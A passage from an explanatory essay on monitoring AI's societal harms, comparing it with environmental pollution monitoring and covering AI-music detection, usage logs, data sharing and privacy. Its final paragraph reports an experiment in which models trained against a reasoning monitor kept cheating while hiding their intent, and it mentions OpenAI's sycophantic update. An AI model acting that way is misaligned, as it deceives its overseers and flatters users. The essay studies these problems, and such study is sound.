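| September 2025 | Over 30,000 | 28% |
| April 2026 | Almost 75,000 | 44% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days |

Dividing the number of detected AI tracks by their share of uploads suggests that other uploads also rose between September and April, from about 77,000 to 95,000 a day. Some of those may be AI tracks the detector missed.

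AI tracks make up a much smaller share of listening than of uploads. Wendel reports that they account for only 1–3% of listening on Deezer, and that up to 85% of their plays in 2025 were fraudulent. Deezer keeps the tracks out of its recommendations, so listening might be higher on a service that recommends them. Deezer also sells its detector, which gives it an interest in making the problem look serious, though the low listening figures do little to serve that interest.

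### Which harms leave a trace

Digital systems are easier to record in detail than natural ones. A chatbot company can log every request and reply, whereas nobody in 1960 kept daily samples of the chemicals in cormorants. If researchers later suspect that a model gave dangerous advice about a particular drug, they can search old conversations for it, provided the company has kept them.

Harm outside the conversation is harder to trace. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes people who pay more than others for the same service and never find out, because they can't see how the technology treats anyone else. They therefore have no reason to report an incident. The essay on forever chemicals gives the similar example of ranking software that repeatedly places some job candidates lower.

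In a 2025 paper in *Science*, summarised by the University of Cambridge, Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias propose public registries modelled partly on those for polluted waterways. They also suggest adding information about digital technology to existing records, such as death registers and databases of domestic violence. Those records would capture serious harm even if the AI company never heard of it. But someone would first have to suspect a connection and add a question about AI to the form, and the person filling it in would have to know that AI was involved.

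AI rarely leaves a mark as specific as the penis that tributyltin pollution causes female snails to grow. Text from a chatbot can look like a person's writing, and a lost job has many possible causes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* discusses embedding identifiable patterns in a model's output so that investigators can trace it. This would help identify the source of a fake recording, but would be little use for tracing a decision someone made after reading unmarked advice.

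### Baselines and people who were never exposed

Governments have decades of figures from before chatbots on general outcomes such as deaths, exam results and employment. Usage logs go back no further than the product itself. Deezer began running its detector for AI-generated music only in 2025, but if it still has the older audio, it could run the detector on that too, as chemists test old samples from a specimen bank.

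Unlike investigators of ozone or vultures, companies can also give a new model to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else, as OpenAI did on a small scale before releasing its update. Random selection makes the groups alike in everything but the model, so a difference in their later behaviour is good evidence of its effect. The trial failed to stop the update because OpenAI measured whether users liked the model, not whether it was good for them.

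Comparisons are much weaker when people choose their own exposure. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) compared heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random group of users, and linked some of their survey answers to automated analysis of their conversations. If heavy users are lonelier, the chatbot may have made them so, or lonely people may talk to it more. The random group also used ChatGPT, so the comparison had no unexposed group.

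For society as a whole, an unexposed group may be impossible to find. People who never use a chatbot still compete for jobs with people who do, and may hear AI-generated songs. Stein and colleagues suggest comparing economic outcomes between regions with different amounts of AI use. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between Indian districts after the vultures disappeared, because regions that adopt AI early are likely to differ in wealth and education too.

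### Trends that outlast the models

Orben and Matias warn that products can change daily or weekly and adapt to each user, so a study may be out of date before it is finished. A steady change of 1% a year can easily take six years to detect. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. At that pace, about 30 updates would pass before such a trend was detected, and nobody could say which of them had caused it.

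Usage data can reveal some changes much faster because there is so much of it. Suppose the share of conversations about self-harm rises from 1.0% to 1.1%. In two random samples of 250,000 conversations each, the difference would be about 3.5 standard errors, so an analyst could find it within days. The evidence is weaker if a few people hold many of the conversations. These data also measure only what people talk about. Any change in the number of people who hurt themselves would appear later, in much noisier records.

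Frequent updates can help with attribution, since the company knows the date of each one. If a behaviour appears when an update arrives and stops when the company withdraws it, the update is a very likely cause. Such a clean comparison is rare with pollution, and it requires regular measurements. The sample in Anthropic (2026), *Learning curves*, ran from 5 to 12 February, when a new Claude model came out. Another had come out since the previous sample, so a difference between the two reports could come from the models, the users or the time of year. The June report's continuous daily sampling should make these causes easier to separate.

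### Who has to share what

Most of the best data belongs to companies, which can disclose it quickly if they want to. OpenAI published a detailed account of its sycophantic update four days after it began withdrawing the update. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes an Anthropic pilot in which research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each asked their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis on its own systems and released only aggregate findings.

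These disclosures are voluntary, and 3M's long silence about PFOS shows how much a company can know before the public does. In the pilot, outsiders chose the questions but depended on Anthropic for the sample and the system that analysed it. Stein and colleagues point to Britain's Digital Economy Act of 2017, which lets the national statistics office compel businesses to answer surveys. A similar power over AI companies could produce regular figures on use by industry or region. It would be less useful for finding something unexpected, because officials have to know what to ask for.

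Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy of an openly released model, so no single company sees how people use it, and nobody can reliably withdraw the copies. In that respect an open model resembles a persistent chemical, which remains in the environment after production stops. A model that one company hosts is more like diclofenac, which governments could ban from veterinary use.

Another approach is to rely on evidence that companies do not control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an international body, with funding independent of the industry, to monitor what highly capable AI agents are doing. The body would use public sources and work with the government institutes that have access to closed data. It could find public signs of an agent out of control, but it would have little access to private conversations.

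### Privacy and rare cases

Storing chatbot conversations raises a privacy problem that storing fish in a specimen bank does not, because people tell chatbots things they would not want a stranger to read. In the survey *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 47.0% of respondents had used ChatGPT for health advice and 26.7% for mental health support, although many had reservations about its privacy.

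Systems like Clio are a reasonable compromise for common uses, since an analyst can learn that thousands of people ask about sleep without reading what any of them wrote. But their privacy protection is imperfect. *CLIOPATRA*, as its subtitle indicates, is about extracting private information from the summaries they produce.

Protecting privacy also makes unexpected problems harder to find. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. If a system samples one conversation in 100 and discards groups smaller than 50, a new problem has to occur in about 5,000 conversations, on average, before it reaches an analyst. By contrast, a handful of unusual cancers was enough to reveal the danger of the hormone DES. A company could lower the minimum for topics such as poisoning or suicide, but only for those someone had thought of in advance.

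Topic labels for AI conversations are safe to store for decades, but nobody can use them to answer a question that the people who chose the categories did not anticipate. Full conversations would be far more useful to a future investigator but would do far more damage if they leaked. Strict access rules, like those that specimen banks apply to their samples, would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

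### When people and models react

Counting dogwhelks does not change their behavior, but people who know that researchers will read their conversations may avoid embarrassing subjects or decline to take part. Stein and colleagues list this bias as a drawback of using shared chat logs. The privacy survey suggests that worry alone does not stop many people from discussing their health, but it can't show what they left out.

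Uploaders have a stronger motive to adapt. Deezer's detector works best on music from known tools, and Michigan Public reports that people can get around it. A fall in the count of AI tracks could mean that fewer were being uploaded or that more were escaping detection. Companies may also respond to measurement. Stein and colleagues warn that requiring companies to publish figures on misuse could reward them for detecting less of it.

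Models can change too, if a company trains them on monitoring results. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor detected cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers used the monitor's verdict in training, models under strong pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid the intention. A company can avoid this by keeping some measurements out of training, though it then gives up a direct way to correct the behaviour it finds. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in both training and testing led to a milder version of the same problem.
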